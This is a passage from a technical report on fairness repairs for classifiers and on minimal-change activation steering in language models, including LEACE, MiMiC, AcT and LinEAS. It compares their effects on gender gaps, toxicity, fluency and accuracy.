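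In a large population, the most accurate rule that gives groups equal pass rates sets a separate pass mark for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends this known result to partial parity and other definitions of fairness. If fairness instead requires that the people accepted from each group succeed equally often, the most accurate rule may include an upper limit that excludes the people with the highest scores.

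*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes MFOpt, which instead chooses at random which decisions to flip. It uses a fixed probability for each combination of group and original decision, set to minimise the expected number of changed decisions. In the example, it could reject each of B's two successful applicants with probability one half, even though one of them is certain to repay.

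### How far fair models disagree

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured this freedom on five datasets: Adult Income, Dutch census records, bank marketing, credit-card defaults and COMPAS, which records whether US defendants reoffended. On each they trained an ordinary neural network and then applied five methods for reaching parity. One re-encodes the data to hide the group and retrains the network. Adversarial training trains a new model against a second network that predicts the group. Constrained retraining adds parity as a condition. The last two keep the original network; one flips its low-confidence decisions, and the other sets a separate pass mark for each group.

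On every dataset, of the people whose decisions at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had them changed by every method. The overlap is low partly because some methods changed fewer decisions than others, and it cannot exceed the smallest share of decisions changed by a method divided by the largest. On the credit data, flipping unsure decisions changed 0.4% of decisions and constrained retraining changed 18%, so the overlap could be about 2% at most. On Adult the limit is 45%, so there the methods did change different people's decisions. The models also differed in accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 73% on COMPAS.

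Three of the methods can be compared more cleanly on Adult, where "accepted" means that the model predicts an income above $50,000. With all three, the lower acceptance rate was at least 90% of the higher one.

| Method | Decisions changed | Accuracy | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Re-encoded data | 11.7% | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
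| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Flipping unsure decisions | 11.2% | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

These repairs are almost the same size and have similar accuracy and parity. But re-encoding the data doubled women's acceptance rate, while flipping low-confidence decisions left women's rate unchanged and cut men's by two thirds.

Repeating the training can also change who is affected. Over ten runs on Adult, constrained retraining changed 19% of decisions on average, but only 0.06% of people got a changed decision in every run. Separate pass marks changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and 8.5% of people got a changed decision in every run. More than a third of the changes from constrained retraining worked against parity, by accepting men or rejecting women, though Krco and colleagues note that some of these may help keep the model accurate.

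Such disagreement also exists without any fairness requirement. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, study all the ways of deciding a fixed set of cases that come within some tolerance of the best possible accuracy. They derive each person's chance of getting a different decision, which depends partly on how certain the prediction was. They also find that a model picked at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest one. Having many models to choose from makes individual decisions look arbitrary, but it also lets a company look for a fairer model. This matters under US discrimination law because a company can be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would meet its business needs.

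### Spending a fixed number of changes

Suppose a company allows only K changed decisions. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, work out how close to parity it can get. Let a people pass in the disadvantaged group, which has m members, and b in the advantaged group, which has n. If the company approves j more people in the disadvantaged group and rejects K − j in the other, the ratio of the pass rates becomes

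> (n/m) × (a + j) / (b − K + j).

Its derivative with respect to j has the same sign as b − a − K for every j. Up to the point of parity, the best plan therefore uses only approvals if K is less than b − a, and only rejections if K is greater. In the six-applicant example K equals b − a, so approving and rejecting came out equal.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people pass in the advantaged group and 80 of 400 in the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.4. Approving ten more people in the disadvantaged group raises the ratio to 0.45, while rejecting ten more in the advantaged group raises it to 0.5. Full parity takes 120 approvals or 30 rejections. In general, the number of changes needed to close a given gap is proportional to the size of the group whose decisions change, so the plan with the fewest changes alters decisions only in the smaller group. When the smaller group is the advantaged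 one, that plan only adds rejections and helps nobody. On the Adult dataset it would have helped women, since about two thirds of the people in the data are men. This result ignores accuracy, and acting on it requires knowing everyone's group.

RBMD (Ratio-Based Model Debiasing), the rescaling method from Di Gennaro and colleagues' earlier paper, needs group labels only during training. It computes

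> new score = σ( r(x) × log-odds of the old score ),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability and r(x) is a factor that a small neural network calculates from the person's features. Log-odds are positive for scores above 0.5 and negative below, so a positive factor only changes how confident the score is, while a negative one reverses the decision. Training minimises

> prediction loss − λ₁ × adversary's loss + λ₂ × average of (r(x) − 1)².

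The adversary is a second network trained to predict each person's group from the new log-odds. When its predictions are poor, the log-odds contain little information about the group.

The last term limits how many decisions are reversed. Every reversal needs a negative factor, which carries a penalty above 1, so the share of reversed decisions can never exceed the average penalty. The penalty can still be high when few decisions are reversed, since doubling someone's log-odds adds a penalty of 1 and reverses nothing. A factor of −0.01 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.49, with the same penalty as using that factor to reverse a score of 0.51, so only the prediction loss protects the old model's most confident decisions.

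COMMOD, the method in the 2025 paper, also requires that people can understand the changes. Its ideal version maximises accuracy while keeping fairness above one limit and the share of changed decisions below another. If all the probabilities were known, the best rule would pass people according to a weighted sum of their chance of a good outcome, their chance of belonging to the protected group and the old model's decision. In practice, COMMOD uses RBMD's objective but builds the factor from a few "concepts", each a weighted sum of features. Extra penalties favour concepts that use few features and overlap little. Since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still linear, the people whose decisions change all lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of features. Everyone on that side gets the opposite decision, including any who would otherwise have moved in the right direction for parity.

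Both papers repair a logistic regression on data about law students and on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. Changing more decisions usually makes a model fairer, so the papers compare models with similar fairness and accuracy. RBMD changed fewer decisions than adversarial training and a linear score adjustment called LPP. On COMPAS, a version of LPP that uses group labels changed fewer than RBMD in one comparison, but the difference was within the noise. COMMOD also changed the fewest decisions, though its advantage was small among the least fair models.

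RBMD made fewer changes without losing much accuracy or fairness. Its trade-off between the two was better than LPP's on the law data, equal to LPP's on COMPAS, and almost as good as that of adversarial training. Methods that know each person's group at prediction time generally did better. In one law-school run, RBMD reached a pass-rate ratio of 0.68 with 73% accuracy, mostly by accepting people whom the old model had rejected. The unrepaired model in the COMMOD tests had a ratio of 0.28 and 80% accuracy.

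In a COMPAS example, COMMOD changed 8% of decisions, raising the ratio from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowering accuracy from 66% to 62%. A four-point drop in accuracy from changing 8% of decisions means that about three quarters of the changed decisions went from right to wrong, judged by the recorded outcomes.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested whether the changes were easy to describe by training small decision trees to predict whose decision had changed. The trees did this better for COMMOD than for adversarial training or FRAPPE, which adds a correction to the old score. Explaining FRAPPE afterwards did not work as well, because replacing its correction with a decision tree made the model much less fair. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that repairs decision trees directly by reversing the outcome of selected branches or splitting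 them further, while limiting how much the model's behaviour changes overall.

### Levelling down

Rejecting B's 0.6 applicant produces parity without helping anyone in A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it underlies a well-known objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when nobody gains. Many people find that absurd because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

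Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods routinely level down, which means they make the better-off group worse off. Parity constrains only the difference between the groups' rates, so developers pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases, so the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until the two are equal.

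The main example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can flag more of the uncertain Black patients for follow-up, but this also produces more false alarms. Once flagging more of them would produce too many false alarms, the only way to close the remaining gap is to stop flagging some white patients, which leaves their cancers undetected and doesn't help any Black patient.

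When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the disadvantaged group's rate rose as the other group's fell. This was not pure levelling down, in which nobody gains, but the objection is that the disadvantaged group could have gained without the other group losing. Flipping the decisions a model was unsure about on the Adult dataset came much closer to pure levelling down, since men's rate fell and women's did not change.

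One reply is that few egalitarians value only equality. Someone who also cares about welfare can say that levelling down is better for equality but worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection, but it does not support a method that measures only the gap.

Levelling down can also have good indirect effects. In 2004, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Both policies treated everyone alike, but they sent opposite messages. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might hold back a model's performance to force improvements for a neglected group, but they think such justifications rarely apply, because people who enforce parity seldom ask what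 the losses are meant to achieve.

Whether one person's loss helps someone else also depends on scarcity. If an employer has a fixed number of jobs, rejecting one applicant makes room for another. Correct cancer diagnoses are not scarce in this way, so making one patient's diagnosis wrong doesn't help another patient. Most classifiers are not given the number of available places, so the same adjustment can move a benefit from one person to another or take it away without helping anyone, depending on the setting.

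*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that group parity is not a full account of a just distribution. Parity tests whether departures from the just distribution fall systematically on one group. A bank clerk who decides loans by tossing a coin passes that test, but the loans still go to the wrong people. On this view, a gap between groups is evidence of a problem, but closing the gap is not enough to solve it. The paper concedes that enforcing parity can still make every group worse off.

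The objection also suggests a practical fix, setting a minimum pass rate for every group. When Mittelstadt and colleagues did this on Adult, women's rate rose to match men's, which did not fall. This usually lowers accuracy more than ordinary parity does, because it changes decisions the model is more confident about. Mittelstadt and colleagues show the result only on training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the equality requirement but adding a floor, so that no group ends up worse off than it would without any fairness requirement. In the six-applicant example, the floor rules out both rejections, and the most accurate remaining option is to accept A's 0.4 applicant. All this assumes that a yes benefits the person who gets it. A loan that someone cannot repay may not, and a false alarm in cancer screening can lead to unnecessary surgery.

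### Fairness on new data

A repair that achieves parity on the data used to build it may fail on new people. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) tested three repairs in nine experiments, each with 100 different splits into training and test data. The repairs reweighted the training data or flipped the finished model's predictions with calculated probabilities. In four experiments, none of the three achieved full fairness on the test data. Results varied widely between splits in nearly all nine, and the repaired model was often less fair than the original. In 12 of the 27 combinations of repair and experiment, weakening the repair made the model fairer.

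None of the nine experiments measured demographic parity. They used criteria based on errors, such as equal false-positive rates, and one of the repairs aimed at equal error rates even when the test measured something else. They also left the models at their default settings. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a parity repair fails, but the cause it identifies applies to parity as well. Estimates for a small group are noisy, and a repair that responds to them makes noisy decisions. With 50 people in a group and a true pass rate of one half, the observed rate has a standard error of seven percentage points. A single train–test split can easily make a useless repair look successful or a useful one look useless.

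Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a review by Zietlow and colleagues of fairness methods for computer vision, none of which had used held-out data to determine error rates. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves every group with zero training error and no gap between groups to correct. On held-out data, most of the methods had narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

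When Krco and colleagues divided the Adult data by age, women under about 26 were typically accepted at less than half the rate of men the same age, even under models that had nearly closed the overall gap between men and women. Few people that young earn more than $50,000, so they probably contribute too little to the overall acceptance rate of either men or women for the difference to show up there.

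## Moving hidden activations as little as possible

The mathematics used to repair single scores for fairness also applies to a language model's activations, even though each activation has thousands of coordinates and only the later layers use it. Biographies of men and biographies of women produce two distributions of activations, as do toxic and harmless comments. An intervention can move one distribution onto the other, or move both to one in between, while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

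### Erasing a concept

Suppose a company predicts people's occupations from their biographies and doesn't want gender to influence the result. It could try to remove information about gender from the activations before they reach the occupation classifier. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) find the smallest average squared change to the activations that makes a concept undetectable by any linear classifier, meaning one that relies on a weighted sum of the coordinates.

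They first prove that a concept is hidden exactly when every group has the same mean activation. "Hidden" means that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant output, for any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the groups share a mean, the predictor gives the same output at that mean for every group, so always giving that output does at least as well. If the means differ, logistic regression can use the difference to get a lower loss than any constant output.

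To find the cheapest way of equalising two means, let δ be the difference between them, m the overall mean, and S the overall covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Suppose the eraser subtracts a′(x − m) from coordinate i of an activation x. This closes the gap in that coordinate if a′δ = δᵢ, and the mean squared change is a′Sa. It is the cheapest-change problem from the start of the report, with G = S, so a = δᵢS⁻¹δ / (δ′S⁻¹δ). Putting the coordinates together gives

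> new x = x − δ · δ′S⁻¹(x − m) / (δ′S⁻¹δ).

The published formula, x − W⁺PW(x − m), also covers more than two groups. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

For example, suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the first coordinate's mean differs between the two groups, by one unit. Setting the first coordinate to its overall mean would hide the group, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second coordinate. This also hides the group, because the prediction has the same mean in both groups, but the mean squared change is only 0.36.

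An eraser that uses each person's group label can change the activations even less. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows that the smallest edit is then to shift each group's mean to the overall mean. With two groups of equal size, each moves half the difference, and the measured change in the example falls to 0.25. When the groups differ only in their means, this is the same as the barycentre repair. But because the shift depends on the group, it can leave new traces of the group in the data. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE applies the same map to everyone, so it cannot add information about the group.

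### Steering away from toxicity

Erasure makes sense for gender because the company wants the classifier to ignore it. Erasing toxicity from a chatbot's activations is less attractive because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model that can't tell toxic text from harmless text might write toxic text more often. Steering instead leaves the harmless activations alone and moves the toxic ones towards them.

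Let m₀ be the mean activation for toxic text, m₁ the mean for harmless text, and d the change to a toxic activation. If the steered activations must have mean m₁, then d must average m₁ − m₀. The average squared length of a varying vector is the squared length of its average plus its variance around that average, so

> E|d|² = |m₁ − m₀|² + E|d − (m₁ − m₀)|².

The first term is the same for every method that meets the condition. The second is zero only if every toxic activation gets the same shift. The method that moves activations least therefore adds m₁ − m₀, the difference of means, which is a very common steering vector. Singh and colleagues prove this for affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) using Lagrange multipliers. By the argument above, no nonlinear map can move activations less.

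The answer stays the same if some other fixed matrix G sets the cost, and LEACE has the same property. Matching the means fixes the average change in every coordinate, which leaves no direction to choose. In the earlier example with costs 1 and 9, changing G changed the best move because the example required a change in only one number and left the direction open. Matching the means is a demanding condition if the only goal is less toxic output. Steering that minimises the change in the model's predictions has a weaker requirement and usually gives a different direction.

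The proof also applies only to shifting the toxic activations, with a coefficient of 1. But in practice, people often add the vector to every activation, toxic or not, and tune its coefficient by trial and error.

### Matching the spread

Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for toxic text and 3, 5 and 7 for harmless text. Adding the difference in means, 3, to the toxic values gives 4, 5 and 6. The means are now equal, but a cutoff at 6.5 still passes one of the three harmless values and none of the toxic ones. So equal means don't guarantee demographic parity for yes-or-no decisions, even when the decision rule is linear. This doesn't contradict the LEACE theorem, which covers convex losses, because the number of wrong decisions is not a convex loss.

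Singh and colleagues' second method, MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), matches the covariances as well. If S₀ and S₁ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, the cheapest affine map is

> new x = m₁ + W(x − m₀), with W = S₀^(−1/2) (S₀^(1/2) S₁ S₀^(1/2))^(1/2) S₀^(−1/2).

Here S^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is S. For a single coordinate, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. In the example W = 2, so the map is 2x + 1 and the toxic values become 3, 5 and 7. The mean squared change is 9.67, compared with 9 for the plain shift.

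The map 9 − 2x also produces the right mean and variance, but it reverses the order, giving 7, 5 and 3 at a cost of 15. An appendix to the paper remarks that the two conditions determine the map by themselves, which this example contradicts. Minimising the cost is what selects MiMiC. The cost of any map that meets both conditions is

> |m₁ − m₀|² + tr S₀ + tr S₁ − 2 tr(WS₀),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the cheapest map is the one that keeps the new activations as closely correlated with the old ones as possible.

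A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so if both groups are Gaussian, MiMiC moves one distribution onto the other and is the optimal transport map between them. With other distributions, differences in shape can remain. A nonlinear classifier may be able to use them, as may the later layers of a language model, which are also nonlinear.

### Gender and occupation

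Singh and colleagues tested these methods on short web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. To steer, they moved the activations of men's biographies onto those of women's, using a small network that recognised gender with 96.8% accuracy. They then trained a logistic regression to predict occupation. For each occupation, they measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of actual nurses, for example, whom the classifier identified as nurses). Each cell gives the root mean square of these gaps, followed by the accuracy.

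| Language model | Unchanged | LEACE | Difference of means | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.093, 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.070, 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143, 78.6% | 0.133, 79.5% | 0.139, 79.7% | 0.085, 78.3% |

LEACE and the difference of means both equalise means and give almost the same results, barely narrowing the gap on BERT and Llama. MiMiC makes a larger change than the plain shift and narrows the gap by 40% to 58%, while losing at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. It also breaks up the clusters, so that about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours share its gender, roughly what chance would produce. Repairing the classifier's outputs, using a relaxed transport distance, leaves a larger gap and lower accuracy than MiMiC on BERT and GPT-2.

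How much LEACE narrows the gap depends on whether the classifier is trained before or after erasure. In Belrose and colleagues' own test on BERT, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier to the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. A linear classifier can still treat men and women differently after erasure because LEACE equalises their mean activations only over the whole dataset. The means can still differ within an occupation, which is where the gap in true positive rates is measured.

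### When the concept is tangled with the task

A second experiment used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive or negative sentiment inferred from emojis. Each dataset was split evenly by dialect and by sentiment, but Singh and colleagues varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive. They steered the Standard American English activations towards the African-American English ones, then trained a sentiment classifier.

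| Positive share of African-American English tweets | Gap before | Gap after (means) | Gap after (MiMiC) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (means) | Accuracy after (MiMiC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 75% | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text reports lower accuracies for the even split, about 75% to 76%, but a similar accuracy for the most skewed split, 63.5%. It describes the loss of accuracy as moderate, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-point drop in the appendix.

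Some of that drop is welcome, because the intervention is meant to stop the classifier from guessing sentiment from dialect, and in the most skewed dataset that guess is right 95% of the time. But the classifier reaches about 84% with an even split, where dialect is no help, so a fall to 64.7% means it has also lost a lot of real information about sentiment.

In a simple model, positive sentiment adds one unit to an activation in some direction, whatever the dialect. The average is then 0.95 for African-American English tweets and 0.05 for Standard American English tweets, so the difference of means includes 0.9 units of sentiment along with the dialect. Adding this difference to the Standard American English tweets moves the negative ones from 0 to 0.9, close to the positive African-American English tweets at 1. The average difference between positive and negative tweets in this direction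 falls from 1 to 0.19. The shift is the smallest that matches the means, but it removes most of the information the classifier needs. Comparing the dialects separately for positive and negative tweets would avoid this, if sentiment labels are available when computing the vector.

### The nearest fair distribution

Matching the groups may also be more than fairness requires. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution as ideal if the best possible classifier on it is exactly fair, however its user weighs false alarms against misses. Fairness in the paper mostly means equal true positive rates. Suppose that in one group, unqualified applicants score 0 on average and qualified applicants score 2, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other group, the averages are 10 and 14, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores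 are Gaussian and the same share of each group is qualified, this distribution is already ideal. The best classifier that knows each applicant's group uses a separate cutoff for each group and finds the same share of qualified people in both. MiMiC would move an entire group without improving this kind of fairness.

For Gaussian scores and two groups, they prove that a distribution is ideal if and only if three quantities agree across the groups: the share of qualified people, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the original distribution fails this test, they look for the one that passes with the smallest KL divergence from the original. This KL divergence compares distributions of features or activations, not a model's next-token predictions. If only the disadvantaged group may change, the problem is convex and can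 be solved efficiently. If every group may change, the problem is not convex, and in the one-dimensional case they search over a grid.

They also give bounds for a classifier that is optimal for the ideal distribution but makes predictions on the original one. If the KL divergence between the two distributions is K, the gap in true positive rates is at most √(8K), and the error rate differs from its value on the ideal distribution by at most √(2K). With K = 0.02, these limits are 0.4 and 0.2, so the bounds are useful only when the two distributions are extremely close.

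On the Llama-2 biographies, the version that changes one group reduced the gender gap in every occupation. It beat LEACE and MiMiC in many occupations but not all, and every method had an accuracy of 77% to 79%. The guarantee of exact fairness assumes Gaussian activations and the best possible classifier. Real activations may not be Gaussian, and a logistic regression trained on them may not be the best possible classifier. Some gender gaps remained, so the method did not achieve exact fairness here.

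### Toxicity and fluency

For text generation, Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with maps computed from comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. While the model wrote, they changed its final hidden activation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless mean. They sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with a toxicity classifier.

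They measured fluency by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better. In the table, "own text" is the perplexity of the continuations, computed with a larger model, and "WikiText" is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. For the last two rows, they applied the map to every activation, including those closer to the harmless mean.

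| Method | Toxic continuations | Own text | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25% | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Difference of means | 16% | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC | 9% | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Difference of means, every activation | 11% | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, every activation | 3% | 36.4 | 54.0 |

The selective versions hardly affect predictions on Wikipedia. Applying MiMiC to every activation gives the least toxicity but more than doubles WikiText perplexity. The toy example suggests this happens because a map that is optimal for one group can be very bad for activations that were already where they should be. The map 2x + 1 correctly sends 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 5 and 7, but it also sends harmless values of 3, 5 and 7 to 7, 11 and 15.

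DExperts kept the text more fluent than small changes to the activations did. It adjusts the next-token probabilities with additional fine-tuned models, and it produced only 2% toxic continuations with an own-text perplexity of 27.2. Unlike steering, it needs extra training.

### One coordinate at a time

A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million entries, which take a lot of data to estimate. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Activation Transport (AcT), which avoids this by treating each coordinate separately. AcT runs a few hundred source and target sentences through the model and averages each coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. For each coordinate, it then sorts the source values and the target values, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line to the pairs by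 least squares. For example, if the source values are 1, 2, 3 and the target values are 3, 5, 7, the fitted line is 2x + 1.

AcT pairs values by rank, as in the repair of single scores, and approximates the resulting map with a straight line. The line needs only two stored numbers per coordinate and can often be merged into the network's existing weights so that steering takes no extra computation. When AcT is used to reduce toxicity, it leaves values outside the range of the source sample unchanged, because the fitted line is unreliable there. AcT also ignores how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates have the same means and variances in both groups, but a correlation of 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other, AcT changes almost nothing, while MiMiC changes the correlation.

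As in geometric repair, a strength setting λ between 0 and 1 moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its destination:

> new x = (1 − λ)x + λ(ωx + β),

where ω and β are the slope and intercept of the line. Most earlier methods instead add λβ with no upper limit on λ, so users have to find a good value for each model and layer.

Rodríguez and colleagues show that these earlier methods are also straight-line maps. Most have a slope of 1, so they only shift the activations and differ mainly in how they estimate the shift. Of the two exceptions in the comparison, one replaces the chosen coordinates with a constant and the other shrinks them towards zero. In Gemma-2-2B, the activations for toxic and harmless sentences have different spreads, so a pure shift cannot match the two distributions.

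For toxicity, however, matching the spread made no visible difference. At full strength, the sloped map reduced the share of toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.17% to 0.56%, and a pure shift reduced it to 0.54%. The sloped map had slightly larger side effects, lowering the MMLU score by 1.8 points compared with 1.5 for the shift. The two were also about equal on Llama-3-8B. The sloped map had an advantage in making Gemma write about a chosen concept, such as football, because it worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, whereas the shift needed about 2.5.

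An independent test found that AcT's side effects depend heavily on the target. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) applied AcT at full strength to all layers of Gemma-2-2B. Suppressing toxicity reduced the share of toxic continuations from 34% to 8%, barely changed perplexity on WikiText and lowered MMLU from 55.0% to 52.4%. Inducing one of seven everyday concepts raised the share of texts containing it from 2% to 71%, but perplexity rose from 32 to 91 and MMLU fell to 46.6%. Some of the extra perplexity arguably comes from inducing the concept successfully, since a model that keeps bringing up football should be worse at predicting articles about other things, but this doesn't explain the drop in MMLU.

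Dixon and colleagues also gave more weight to the example sentences that best express the concept. This usually strengthened the effect for toxicity. For concept induction on Gemma, weighting made AcT barely better at producing the concept (72%), but perplexity rose above 1,000 and the MMLU score fell to 27%, close to chance on four-choice questions.

### From one layer to the next

All the optimality proofs above concern activations at one layer. The formulas don't include the effect of later layers on the change before it reaches the output. This becomes a practical problem when a method intervenes at several layers. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so a shift made at the first layer is still present at the second. If the method then adds the second layer's full difference of means, the activation overshoots.

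AcT deals with this by fitting its maps in layer order, recomputing the activations after each change before fitting the next map. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which uses the same kind of straight-line map but trains the maps for all layers together. It minimises the sum, over all layers and coordinates, of the squared Wasserstein distance between the steered source activations and the original target activations. Because an early map affects the distances at every later layer, gradient descent can adjust it to reduce those distances too.

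They compared the methods using only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The second row for each model shows the results of adding the difference of means at every layer without correcting for the shifts made at earlier layers.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No steering | 4.0% | 14.8 | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means, all layers | 0.8% | 23.5 | 26.9% |
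| Gemma-2-2B | AcT | 1.6% | 14.8 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | LinEAS | 0.7% | 15.5 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | No steering | 4.3% | 8.5 | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Difference of means, all layers | 0.1% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | AcT | 2.2% | 8.7 | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | LinEAS | 2.3% | 8.4 | 48.1% |

Repeating the "smallest" shift at every layer made both models, Gemma and DeepSeek, produce gibberish. Gibberish is rarely toxic, so their low toxicity means little. Applying the shift only at the middle layer did little harm but didn't reduce toxicity. LinEAS was clearly better than AcT on Gemma and about equal to it on DeepSeek, but it takes over nine minutes to fit, compared with 16 seconds for AcT.

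LinEAS can also include a penalty that leaves most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of them reduced toxicity about as much as changing all of them, with lower perplexity and a higher MMLU score. Adding the penalty preserved the model's other abilities better than using the Wasserstein loss alone.

In a more extreme case, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of seven language models, fitting the layers in order. They measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. For Pythia-12B this rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Erasing the same number of random directions raised it only to 0.63, while an older eraser that changes the activations more raised it to 4.69. LEACE did less damage than the older eraser in all seven models. Some of the damage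 comes from the choice of target, since a model that cannot tell nouns from verbs ought to predict text badly. Even so, after the smallest linear erasure at each layer, Pythia-12B did worse than predicting tokens by their overall frequency, which takes 2.66 bits per byte.

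## Steering by the smallest change in the model's predictions

The steering methods described so far keep the shift in the activations short. A short shift can still change the output a lot, because a network is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations towards different directions without changing their length. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence in the predictions, varied up to about 70-fold between directions.

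The model's output also changes unevenly as the shift in activations grows. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which small changes hardly affect the output. At the boundaries, a small change can alter the output sharply, so doubling a steering vector may do almost nothing or far more than double its effect.

Moving in a straight line between two ordinary activations can also produce predictions that neither of them would give. Suppose one final-layer activation gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. Halfway between them, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original values, so each city gets 0.24 and "the" gets 0.52. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry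 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, saw something similar when they steered Llama-3.1-8B from one weekday to another. Probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any weekday. Steering along a longer, curved path through the average activations for the days in between kept the predictions closer to natural ones.

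Two methods from 2026 measure a shift by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. Dual steering does this at the last layer and FishBack at earlier ones.

### Adding a probe to an activation

Let x be the final activation and w_y the row of the output matrix for token y, so that p(y) is proportional to exp(x′w_y). A linear probe for a concept, such as female rather than male, is a vector b for which b′x plus a constant gives the log-odds of the concept. A common way to steer is to add a positive multiple of b to x, which raises the score b′x.

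Park and colleagues object that adding a probe to an activation combines two different kinds of object. An activation is a position, while a probe is a list of rates, each giving the change in score per unit of one coordinate. If we record a coordinate in units a tenth as large, its value in every activation becomes ten times larger, and the probe's weight must become ten times smaller to give the same score. Adding the probe then moves the activation only a hundredth as far along that coordinate as before, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

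Their alternative describes the same prediction by its *dual coordinates*, the average token vector under the predicted probabilities:

> e(x) = Σ p(y) w_y.

This is the expected output embedding. To keep the probabilities the same when the units change, the token vectors must change in the same way as the probe, so their average does too. Adding b to e(x) therefore gives the same result in any units.

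It also gives the smallest change in the prediction. Let A(x) = log Σ exp(x′w_y), so that log p(y) = x′w_y − A(x). For a starting activation x₀,

> KL(old ‖ new) = A(x) − A(x₀) − e(x₀)′(x − x₀).

To minimise this subject to b′x = c, use a Lagrange multiplier t. The derivative of A is e(x), so the condition for a minimum is

> e(x) = e(x₀) + t b.

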